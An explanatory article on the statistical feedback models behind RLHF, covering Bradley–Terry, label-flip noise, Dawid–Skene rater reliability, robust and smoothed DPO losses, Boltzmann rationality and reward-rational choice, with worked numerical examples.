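# How formal analyses of preference learning model human feedback

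## What does a learning system assume when it reads a human choice?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. With only that training, it tends to reproduce what the text contained, including harmful material. RLHF then trains it to give responses that people prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant technique for this, though it is no longer the only one. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* also lists fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics. Preferences matter most when a program can't check the answer, such as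 when deciding which of two explanations is clearer.

A choice is thin evidence of what a person values, because it shows only which of two responses the person picked. Inferring values from that choice requires a feedback model, which is an assumed rule that links values to answers. Researchers have proposed several, and they differ on basic matters such as whether a minority answer is a mistake. The same answers can therefore support different conclusions about what people want, depending on the model.

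### From comparisons to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers start with a language model fine-tuned on good example responses and have it produce two responses to the same prompt. A rater (also called an annotator or labeler) reads both and marks the better one. The developers then use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs this number.

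The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model is now called the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward those that scored well. The reward model replaces the human raters at this stage, and it is reliable only for responses that resemble the ones they compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model they started with. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce odd text that happens to score highly.

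Some information is lost before the mathematical analysis begins. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows one rating interface with an eight-point scale and no option for a tie, and another with a button for "about the same". Almost everyone then reduces the answers to a chosen response and a rejected one, so the record doesn't show whether a rater preferred the chosen response strongly or only barely.

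### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard feedback model for these records is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Put another way, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give an even split. A gap of 1 gives A about 73% of the choices, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%.

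The Bradley-Terry model implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If raters favour A over B by three to one, and B over C by three to one, they must favour A over C by nine to one. Real raters may not behave this way. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how the statistician I. J. Good used this requirement to derive the model's formula in 1955.

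To fit a reward model, developers look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With n comparisons, they maximise the log-likelihood

L(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ)).

Each comparison contributes one term to the log-likelihood. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the term is about −0.13, close to the upper limit of zero. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the term is about −2.13. Fitting maximizes the sum of these terms over the whole dataset, which can mean accepting a worse term for one comparison to improve others. When many raters judge one pair and nothing else constrains the scores, the best-fitting gap predicts the split observed among the raters.

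Rewards enter this sum only as differences, so adding a constant to the score of every response to a given prompt does not change the likelihood. Scores of 3 and 2 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 103 and 102. In statistical terms, reward differences are identifiable, meaning recoverable in principle from unlimited data, but reward levels are not. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 5 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a response that scores 4 on another. The scores also have no natural zero, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a choice between two excellent answers from a choice between two terrible ones.

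### The policy that the penalty allows

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy π that maximises, averaged over prompts,

(expected reward under π) − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The positive number τ sets the weight of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses τ. Many other papers use β, which is confusing because β is also the usual symbol for how reliably a rater picks the better option.

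The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy, π*, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/τ), then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective for each prompt can be rewritten as τ log Z(x) − τ × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. Adding the undetectable constant to every reward on a prompt also leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

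Combining the two formulas shows how strongly the trained model favors the response that most raters prefer. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, raters choose A by three to one, and the reward model captures that ratio exactly. With τ = 1, the optimal policy also produces A three times as often as B. With τ = 0.5 the ratio becomes nine to one, and with τ = 0.1 it is about 59,000 to one. The same moderate preference among raters can therefore become near-certainty in the model, depending on τ, a weight that developers set for reasons of training stability.

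Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the solution to write the reward of a response as τ × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can then fit the policy to the comparisons by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. As Liu and colleagues note, DPO still assumes that people's choices depend on a single hidden score for each response, and that the Bradley–Terry model links those scores to choices.

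### What the answer is about, and how it goes wrong

Any feedback model rests on separate assumptions about the target, which is what the feedback is about, and the error process, which is how answers depart from that target. Papers often give an equation for the error process but describe the target in only a sentence of prose, or don't state it.

The clearest example of changing only the target comes from work on robots and simulated agents, where raters compare short clips of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, observe that nearly everyone had assumed that raters judge a clip by its "partial return", the sum of rewards collected within it. They propose that raters instead judge its "regret", meaning how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best available ones. In one of their example clips, a fast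 car is heading straight for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the car that scrapes the wall has lost any reward by the end of its clip, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will prefer the clip of the car about to crash. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the escape, as most viewers presumably would.

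Knox and colleagues put partial return and regret through the same logistic formula, so their two models assume the same error process and differ only in what the rater is judging. When they collected preferences from people in a grid-world driving-style task, regret predicted the answers better, and the reward functions learned with it produced policies that better matched people's wishes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer according to regret but the learner assumes partial return. The learner then recovers a measure of how each action compares with the best one and treats it as reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the predominant fine-tuning method for language models follows from either assumption. This makes the issue harder to see there, because two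 teams could run the same code with different views of what their raters had judged.

Coyne describes three roles that raters might have in setting the target for a language model. They may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may be supplying evidence, either about some fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave. The role matters when the designers disagree with the raters' answer. If the raters' job was to imitate the designers, the designers can simply overrule them. If the raters were supplying evidence, the designers have to weigh it. If the raters had authority, the designers have a reason to comply even when they remain unconvinced.

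Raters with the same true reward can make different kinds of errors. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, simulates two such kinds of rater. One follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly when the two clips have similar rewards. The other always identifies the better clip, but the simulation flips its label at a fixed rate, regardless of how hard the comparison is.

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can tell whether a choice reflects a preference or an error. With real people, the researcher can't tell from a single choice, because someone who picks B may have wanted B, or may have wanted A and chosen B by mistake.

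### Seventy for A, thirty for B

A small example makes the trade-off concrete. One hundred raters see the same prompt and the same two responses. Seventy prefer A and thirty prefer B. Here are some of the things that could have happened:

- A is the correct answer for everyone, and the thirty misread something or clicked the wrong button.
- All the raters value the responses in the same way, A is modestly better, and people facing a fairly close choice sometimes take the lesser option.
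- Someone planted or altered part of the answers, and the honest split was different.
- The raters were there to decide the matter, and they decided for A.
- The raters belong to two groups with different values, and each person answered accurately for themselves.
- Many of the raters had no real opinion and answered because the form required it.
- A contains an appealing falsehood that misled most of the people who chose it.

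A standard reward model receives the same seventy records of one kind and thirty of the other in every case, so it learns the same reward gap between A and B, and the optimiser arrives at the same policy. But the sensible response depends on what caused the split. If some people chose B by mistake, the system should produce A every time. If the users fall into two groups with different preferences, it might need to ask each user which group they belong to. If people chose A because it is an appealing falsehood, the system should produce B.

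In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind treating a tally of people's choices as a measurement: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are a fair approximation when one response is clearly better, but much less so for contested questions of value. Research on disagreement has concentrated on how to combine answers. Liu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty there is deciding what to estimate, which could be an average over everyone, a value for each subgroup or person, or some robust compromise.

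### Where the formula came from

The Bradley–Terry formula is much older than language models and was developed for different purposes. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 as a statistical method for paired comparisons. The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce supplied the ideas that matter most for interpreting human choices.

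Thurstone's 1927 account treats choice as a matter of perception. Each item has a true strength, a person perceives each strength with some random error, and the person picks whichever item seems stronger at that moment. Someone who picks the weaker item has therefore misperceived the strengths. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result is a close relative of Bradley–Terry that usually gives very similar fits. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, the result is exactly Bradley–Terry.

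Luce's 1959 derivation treats the choice itself as random and involves no misperception. He started from an axiom about choice probabilities, which implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The axiom also implies that every option has a positive weight and that people choose each one with probability proportional to that weight. For two options, this is again the Bradley–Terry formula. Economists and psychologists widely use the rule to describe behaviour, and in AI research it underlies the idea of a noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, person.

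So one equation has two readings, and a good fit to the data cannot show which is right. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty derivations of the formula. One describes a contest between two teams in which the first to score wins, and an upset does not mean anyone made an error. Under Thurstone's reading, the thirty raters who chose B mistook a weaker response for the stronger one, and a learner should try to correct for their mistakes. Under Luce's, a tendency to choose B some of the time is a fact about these people, and it is less obvious that a learner should remove it.

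## What if a label is a correct answer with random errors?

The simplest explanation for the thirty raters who chose B is that they got it wrong. On this view, every comparison has a correct answer that the rater tries to report, but the recorded label is occasionally the opposite by accident. Statisticians call this label noise. They developed the idea for tasks such as medical diagnosis, where a correct answer clearly exists, and researchers applied it to preferences with few changes.

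The basic form has a single parameter, the flip rate ε, which is the probability that a recorded comparison is the reverse of the true one. Flips happen independently and at the same rate for every prompt, response and rater. If A is the true winner with probability p, the probability q of a record in A's favour is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If A is certainly better, p = 1 and A wins a share 1 − ε of the records. Papers on language models usually take p from the Bradley–Terry model instead, so each label is first drawn with a probability that depends on the reward gap, then possibly flipped. The factor 1 − 2ε measures how much of the true signal is left. It is 0.4 at a flip rate of 30% and zero at 50%, where each record is a fair coin toss, so analyses assume that ε is below one half.

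Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an early version of this model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the work that brought human comparisons into modern reinforcement learning. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. They fitted the rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula but assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

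The reason for the adjustment was that people keep making some errors however lopsided the comparison is. Under the plain formula, a rater facing a reward gap of 10 picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. The contractors surely erred more often than that, since they answered a typical query in three to five seconds. A single error at that gap adds a term of about −10 to the log-likelihood, which is enough to distort the fitted rewards. With the adjustment, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so no term falls below about −3.

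### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A single error rate is crude if some raters are more careful than others. Checking each rater against known answers would reveal the difference, but often nobody has the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) solved this problem for patient records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

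Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each answer for each possible true answer. The fitting procedure starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority answer on each item. It estimates how often each rater matches those answers, then recomputes the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to raters who look more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. With two options and equal error rates in both directions, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), so one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

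The procedure can estimate each rater's accuracy without using any correct answers because it relies on how often raters agree. If a rater is right with probability a, then c = 2a − 1 is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Two raters who err independently agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.16 and c₂c₃ = 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same arithmetic gives 80% for rater 2 and 60% for rater 3.

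Two raters give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to determine both of their accuracies. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a general proof that two independent noisy labels per item cannot identify the error rates, and *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) shows that three can. Even with three raters, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%, so the analyst has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

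*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to preference data. It scores each rater's reliability by averaging the correct-answer entries of their confusion matrix, and it discards comparisons whose most probable true answer is a tie. The paper argues that these scores don't unfairly penalise people who judged many ambiguous pairs. That seems too optimistic, because the model doesn't account for how difficult each comparison is. Someone who mostly sees near-ties will match the estimated true answers less often and so look less accurate.

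*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to handle such problems by adding effects for how hard each item is, how sharply it separates good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a simpler alternative called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct answer is σ(ability × easiness), so even an expert is right only about half the time when easiness is near zero.

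### Correcting the training loss

Dawid and Skene's method needs several raters to judge the same items. If a dataset has only one answer per pair, researchers can instead build an assumed flip rate into the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

Let g be the reward gap between A and B that the policy implies under DPO. A record in A's favour costs ℓ(g) = −log σ(g), and a record in B's favour costs ℓ(−g). A popular adjustment is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, adapted to DPO in 2023. It treats each record as partly a vote for the other side, so a record for A costs

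(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g).

Smoothing keeps the model from becoming overconfident about one label. The plain loss on a record for A keeps falling as g grows, while the smoothed loss is lowest at g = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 when ε is 0.1.

But smoothing doesn't undo the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that the smoothed loss is biased, meaning that its average over the possible flips differs from the loss on clean labels. Suppose A is the true winner. A record for A appears with probability 1 − ε and a record for B with probability ε, so the expected smoothed loss is

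((1 − ε)² + ε²)ℓ(g) + 2ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−g).

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18, so on average the learner trains as if 18% of the labels were wrong, with no correction for the errors.

To remove the bias, look for two costs, u for a record in A's favour and v for one in B's, whose averages equal the clean losses whichever response truly won:

(1 − ε)u + εv = ℓ(g)

εu + (1 − ε)v = ℓ(−g).

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε, multiply the second by ε, and subtract. The terms in v cancel, which leaves

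u = ((1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)) / (1 − 2ε).

This is the robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. It subtracts the loss for the reversed label, whereas label smoothing adds it. Suppose the true split in the running example is 75/25, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10, and random flips at a rate of 0.1 turn it into the recorded 70/30. A plain learner infers a gap of 0.85, and a smoothed learner infers 0.66, which is even further from the true gap. The corrected learner recovers the gap of 1.10.

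With the correction, the learner needs more records for the errors to cancel. In DPO, each record pushes the policy toward the recorded winner with a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the recorded loser. Smoothing lowers this weight by ε, and the correction raises it by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 2 when ε is 0.4. Flipped records get the same increase, which pushes the policy further in the wrong direction, so the pushes are right only on average.

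Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the learned policy parameters, of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Compared with clean data, a flip rate of 0.1 multiplies the bound by 1.25, a rate of 0.3 by 2.5 and a rate of 0.4 by 5. Because error shrinks only with the square root of n, the data requirement grows by the squares of those factors. If 10,000 clean comparisons would be enough, the learner needs about 15,600 at a flip rate of 0.1, then 62,500 at 0.3 and 250,000 at 0.4.

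These figures hold under conditions that real training meets only loosely. They assume that ε is known and that the policy is log-linear, which roughly means that training adjusts only the last layer of the network. The reference policy's responses must also vary enough for every parameter to be estimated. For a full neural network, the bound contains a further term that doesn't vanish as the data grows. The proof also keeps the parameters within fixed limits. Without them, the corrected loss on a single record falls without bound as g grows, and a flexible model trained on one label per pair could keep lowering it indefinitely.

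### Tests with artificial flips

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the loss by having GPT-2 large, a small model even then, complete the openings of IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which favored positive reviews. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, took 10,000 of them, and reversed each label with probability 0.4 before training. After 1,000 steps, DPO on clean labels reached an average reward of 0.99. On the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88, smoothed DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model instead: the plain version reached 0.78, the smoothed one 0.87 and the corrected one 0.94.

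This was close to an ideal test for the correction, because the experimenters generated the flips by the same rule that the loss assumes. Their other test used real conversations from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, where nobody knows the flip rate. They tried four values for the rate and got the best results with 0.1. With Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, against 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothed DPO. The gain over plain DPO is respectable but much smaller than in the film-review test.

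Plain training may also work better than these results suggest. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that an uncorrected learner can keep its error near zero at flip rates approaching one half. This requires plenty of data, examples in well-separated clusters, and training that stops after a limited number of steps. The result makes sense because flips at a rate of 30% shrink the recorded advantage of the better response but leave it ahead. Im and Li find that the amount of data needed rises sharply when the examples overlap or the flip rate is very high.

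A correction can also do harm if the assumed rate is wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several methods on simulated data. Its own method gives every comparison a separate reliability weight. At a flip rate of 0.4, this method has a relative error of 0.612, slightly lower than the 0.634 of an older correction called Copas. The paper also reports that methods which assume a positive flip rate have higher errors because of that assumption, as high as 0.722 for one of them.

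The loss in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require an estimate of the flip rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels have a low probability under the current policy. At one setting of its control parameter, a label with a probability of 90% gets nine times the weight of one with a probability of 10%. This protects the policy from bad labels, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels that the policy hasn't yet learned to predict.

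### Flip rates that depend on the item

People presumably make more mistakes on long, confusing responses than on short, clear ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore replace the single ε with a rate for each comparison. They predict it from the length of the responses, how improbable the policy finds the text, and the implied rewards. A logistic formula combines these features into a flip probability εₓ, and training minimises

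−log((1 − εₓ)p + εₓ(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the recorded winner. Christiano and colleagues' adjustment has this form with εₓ fixed at 0.05. The algorithm alternates between updating the flip formula and updating the policy. When εₓ is 0.3, a label with p = 0.9 keeps about 55% of its usual influence on the policy and one with p = 0.1 keeps about 12%. At εₓ = 0.5 a label has no influence, and above that the update treats the recorded loser as the winner.

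In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues built a random rule from such features and reversed the label of every comparison that scored above a threshold. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of the labels reversed, then measured how often the model's implied rewards ranked clean test pairs correctly. Plain DPO scored 52%, robust DPO 48% (slightly worse than guessing), and the new method 71%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 65%, 64% and 79%.

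Robust DPO failed because its correction relies on flips being scattered evenly, so that correct labels outnumber reversed ones on every kind of comparison. In this experiment the reversals were concentrated on particular kinds, where wrong labels could outnumber correct ones. The new method's success should be read more cautiously, because it was fitting the same kind of formula that had produced the flips, although the experimenters gave it only the length features to make the task harder. On the original UltraFeedback labels, it improved ranking accuracy from 68% to 73%, but its win rate in generated text was 66.9%, against 67.0% for plain DPO.

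Raters may also err more in one direction, for example by favouring whichever response appears first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that such asymmetric errors have the same effect on the expected loss as symmetric ones, provided the learner scores a pair by the difference between the two responses' rewards. Swapping the responses reverses both the label and the score, so their order doesn't matter. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) keeps a separate error rate for each direction and lets both vary from item to item. More flexible models like this fit more patterns of error, but they make it harder to tell an error from a preference.

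### Flips or a close choice?

That difficulty exists even with a single flip rate and a single pair. The formula for q has two unknowns, p and ε, but the 100 raters supply only one number, 70%, so every row of this table fits their answers exactly. The third column assumes that the policy learns the true gap, that τ = 0.5, and that the reference policy favours neither response.

| Flip rate | True split between A and B | How often the policy produces A, relative to B | Predicted records for A over a further response C |
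|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70/30 | 5.4 times | 84% |
| 0.1 | 75/25 | 9 times | 82% |
| 0.2 | 83/17 | 25 times | 78% |
| 0.3 | 100/0 | always | 70% |

A flip rate of 0.4 is impossible here, because it cannot produce a split wider than 60/40. Any rate from 0 to 0.3 is possible, and the rate we assume determines how often the policy should produce B, from fairly often at 0 to never at 0.3.

The confusion can also affect whole datasets. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 300,000 simulated labels from the Bradley–Terry model and adds no flips, yet 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless ones. An analyst who counted every choice of the lower-reward option as a flip would report a flip rate of about one third instead of zero.

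The error rate in real datasets is no more certain. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results with a flip rate of 0.1. Im and Li cite work that estimates the noise at above 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic error-detection tool flagged 39% of the items. These numbers measure slightly different things, and none of them comes from checking the labels against independently established correct answers.

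Comparing more responses can help separate the explanations, if the analyst trusts the Bradley–Terry model for the unflipped answers. Suppose B also beats C in 70% of the records. The last column of the table shows what each flip rate predicts for A against C. With no flips, the odds multiply and A should win 84% of the records. If every true preference is certain and all the disagreement comes from flips, A should win only 70%. A hundred raters would be enough to distinguish these two cases fairly well. Distinguishing no flips from a flip rate of 0.1 would take many hundreds of answers, since the predictions are 84% and 82%. Very easy comparisons are more useful, because flips limit agreement even when the choice is obvious. If the better response never wins more than 90% of the records in such comparisons, a flip rate near 0.1 is a natural explanation.

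Developers can also plant questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies such checks and a model in which a rater either answers at random or follows the ideal choice probability. Planted questions measure carelessness directly, but they must have clear answers, and a rater may be more careless or more confused on questions that don't.

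Asking the same people again can reveal lasting differences between them. Thirty raters with a settled preference for B would choose B again. If instead every answer is a fresh draw with a 70% chance of A, raters would repeat their earlier answers only 58% of the time on average. That figure is the same whether the randomness comes from misclicks or from a close choice, so asking again cannot distinguish between the two.

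### When a majority is better than its members

If errors are independent and raters are right more often than not, pooling their answers improves accuracy. If 11 raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such raters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each of the 11 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more raters makes the result worse.

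In the running example, suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and each of the 100 raters errs independently with probability 0.3. If 70 raters choose A and 30 choose B, the odds that A is correct are (0.7/0.3)⁴⁰, or more than 500 trillion to one. Under this model, the 30 labels favoring B are almost certainly errors.

Nearly all of that confidence comes from assuming that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose the members of a panel all get the same 60% of questions right and the same 40% wrong. Their majority is then right 60% of the time, whether the panel has 11 members or a million. Raters who share a language, a set of instructions or a common misconception may be closer to this panel than to the independent one. An adversary who chooses which answers to reverse also breaks the independence assumption.

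Shared mistakes also bias the accuracy estimates from Dawid and Skene's method. Suppose raters 1 and 2 always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while rater 3 answers independently and is right 90% of the time. Raters 1 and 2 agree on every item, and each agrees with rater 3 on 58%. Because the method infers accuracy from agreement, the earlier arithmetic gives raters 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and rater 3 an accuracy of 58%.

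If each comparison has one correct answer, any disagreement must involve error. Pan and colleagues list "subjective bias" as a cause of noise, alongside fatigue and inattention, and their training method drops labels that conflict with the consensus on similar items. This can discard evidence that the thirty raters legitimately prefer B. It can also discard the labels of raters who noticed an appealing falsehood in A that won over the other seventy. Planted questions could catch raters who fall for such a falsehood, but only if the person who wrote the answer key didn't fall for it too.

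## What if a choice is a noisily rational act?

The flip-rate model gives raters the same chance of a slip on an obvious comparison as on a close one. Most people don't behave like that. Someone choosing between two decent summaries may well pick the slightly worse one, but will almost never pick gibberish over a decent summary. Boltzmann rationality builds this difference into the feedback model. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where the rationality parameter β measures how reliably they pick the better option. For two responses this gives

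P(A over B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

With β = 1, the noisily rational model is the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers who fit a standard reward model already use it, whether or not they think of their raters this way.

Under Boltzmann rationality, unlike label noise, the error rate depends on the reward gap. If every rater knows that A is better and the flip rate is 10%, B wins 10% of the records however bad it is. If the raters are Boltzmann-rational, B's share shrinks toward zero as the gap widens. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) concedes that the Boltzmann model misses some nuances of human decision-making, but presents this property as an advantage.

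A low β also differs from the carelessness that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models, in which raters flip a coin on some items. Coin flips limit agreement even when the choice is obvious, but with a low β, agreement can still approach 100% as the gap between the responses grows. At β = 0.5, for example, raters choose the better response more than 99% of the time when the gap is 10.

### What mistakes reveal

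If raters make fewer mistakes as the gap in value between two options widens, a learner can estimate the gap from how often they make mistakes. When 70 of 100 raters choose A, the model treats the other 30 choices as mistakes and implies that β × gap = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90 had chosen A, the figure would be about 2.2.

A rater who never errs could even be less informative than one who sometimes does. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a robot can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A rater who compares the outcomes without error prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their answers don't show whether the robot should gamble. Noisy raters with β = 0.1 choose playing safe over losing 73% of the time. They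 choose winning over playing safe 75% of the time if the prize is 11, but only 71% of the time if it is 9. With enough answers, the learner can compare these rates and work out whether to gamble. But this works only if the errors follow the formula. If raters slip because they are tired, the learner will still treat the slips as information about the prize.

The data also determine only the product of β and the gap. A 70/30 split implies a gap of 0.85 if β is 1 and 0.42 if β is 2. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can separate β from the gap. Researchers usually set the scale by convention. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, starts from Thurstone's model of noisy perception with Gumbel errors and sets the scale of the noise to 1. Knox and colleagues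 likewise drop β, since rescaling the rewards has the same effect. They note an exception when the training loss contains other terms that depend on the size of the rewards.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty is such a case in practice, because the penalty weight τ stays fixed when the scale of the learned rewards changes. Suppose the true reward gap between responses A and B is 0.5 in A's favour, the reference policy favours neither response, and τ = 0.5. If the raters have β = 1, a learner that assumes β = 1 recovers the gap, and the optimal policy produces A 2.7 times as often as B. If the raters have β = 2, the same learner infers a gap of 1, and the policy produces A 7.4 times as often. The policy becomes more one-sided because the second group of raters is more careful, even though both groups assign the same values to the responses.

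### Reward-rational choice

The same rule can interpret much more than comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice that reveals what the person wants. Their formalism has three parts:

- The choice set C contains everything the person could have done. It may be explicit, as when two clips appear on a screen, or implicit, in which case the robot has to assume it.
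- The grounding function ψ maps each option to robot behaviour. It is necessary because the reward function scores behaviour, and a shove or a sentence has no score of its own.
- The probability rule is Boltzmann rationality applied to the grounded options:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option leaves several behaviours possible, the rule uses their expected reward. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function r, multiplies it by P(c | r, C) after seeing the choice c, and rescales the results to add up to one.

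In a comparison, C is {A, B} and ψ leaves each option as it is, which gives back the Bradley–Terry formula.

A physical correction is harder to model as a choice. Suppose a robot arm is passing close to someone's face and the person pushes it away. The choice set contains every push the person could have given. To ground a push, the robot smoothly bends its planned path to run through the new position, keeping the same start and end. It then assumes the person chose this bent path over the paths that other pushes would have produced. From this it can learn that people want more distance, but not whether its destination was a good one, because all the paths end there.

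Switching a robot off carries information because the person could have done nothing instead. Doing nothing maps to the robot's full plan, and pressing the switch maps to the plan up to that moment followed by standing still. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to finishing the plan being worth 2 more or 2 less than stopping. With β = 1, the person would press the switch 12% of the time in the first case and 88% of the time in the second. If the person presses it, the robot should therefore assign an 88% probability to the plan being worse than stopping. By the same arithmetic, leaving the robot running is evidence that the plan is good, provided the person is watching.

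Jeon and colleagues extend the approach to several other signals. If someone tells a robot not to go into the water, standing still would satisfy the instruction, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. An untrodden carpet suggests that people have been choosing to walk around it. The kind of feedback a person gives is also a choice, since someone who reaches for the off switch has decided that a gentle correction wouldn't be enough. To combine signals, the robot multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. The overall scale of these β values is arbitrary, but their ratios set how much weight a push gets relative to a comparison.

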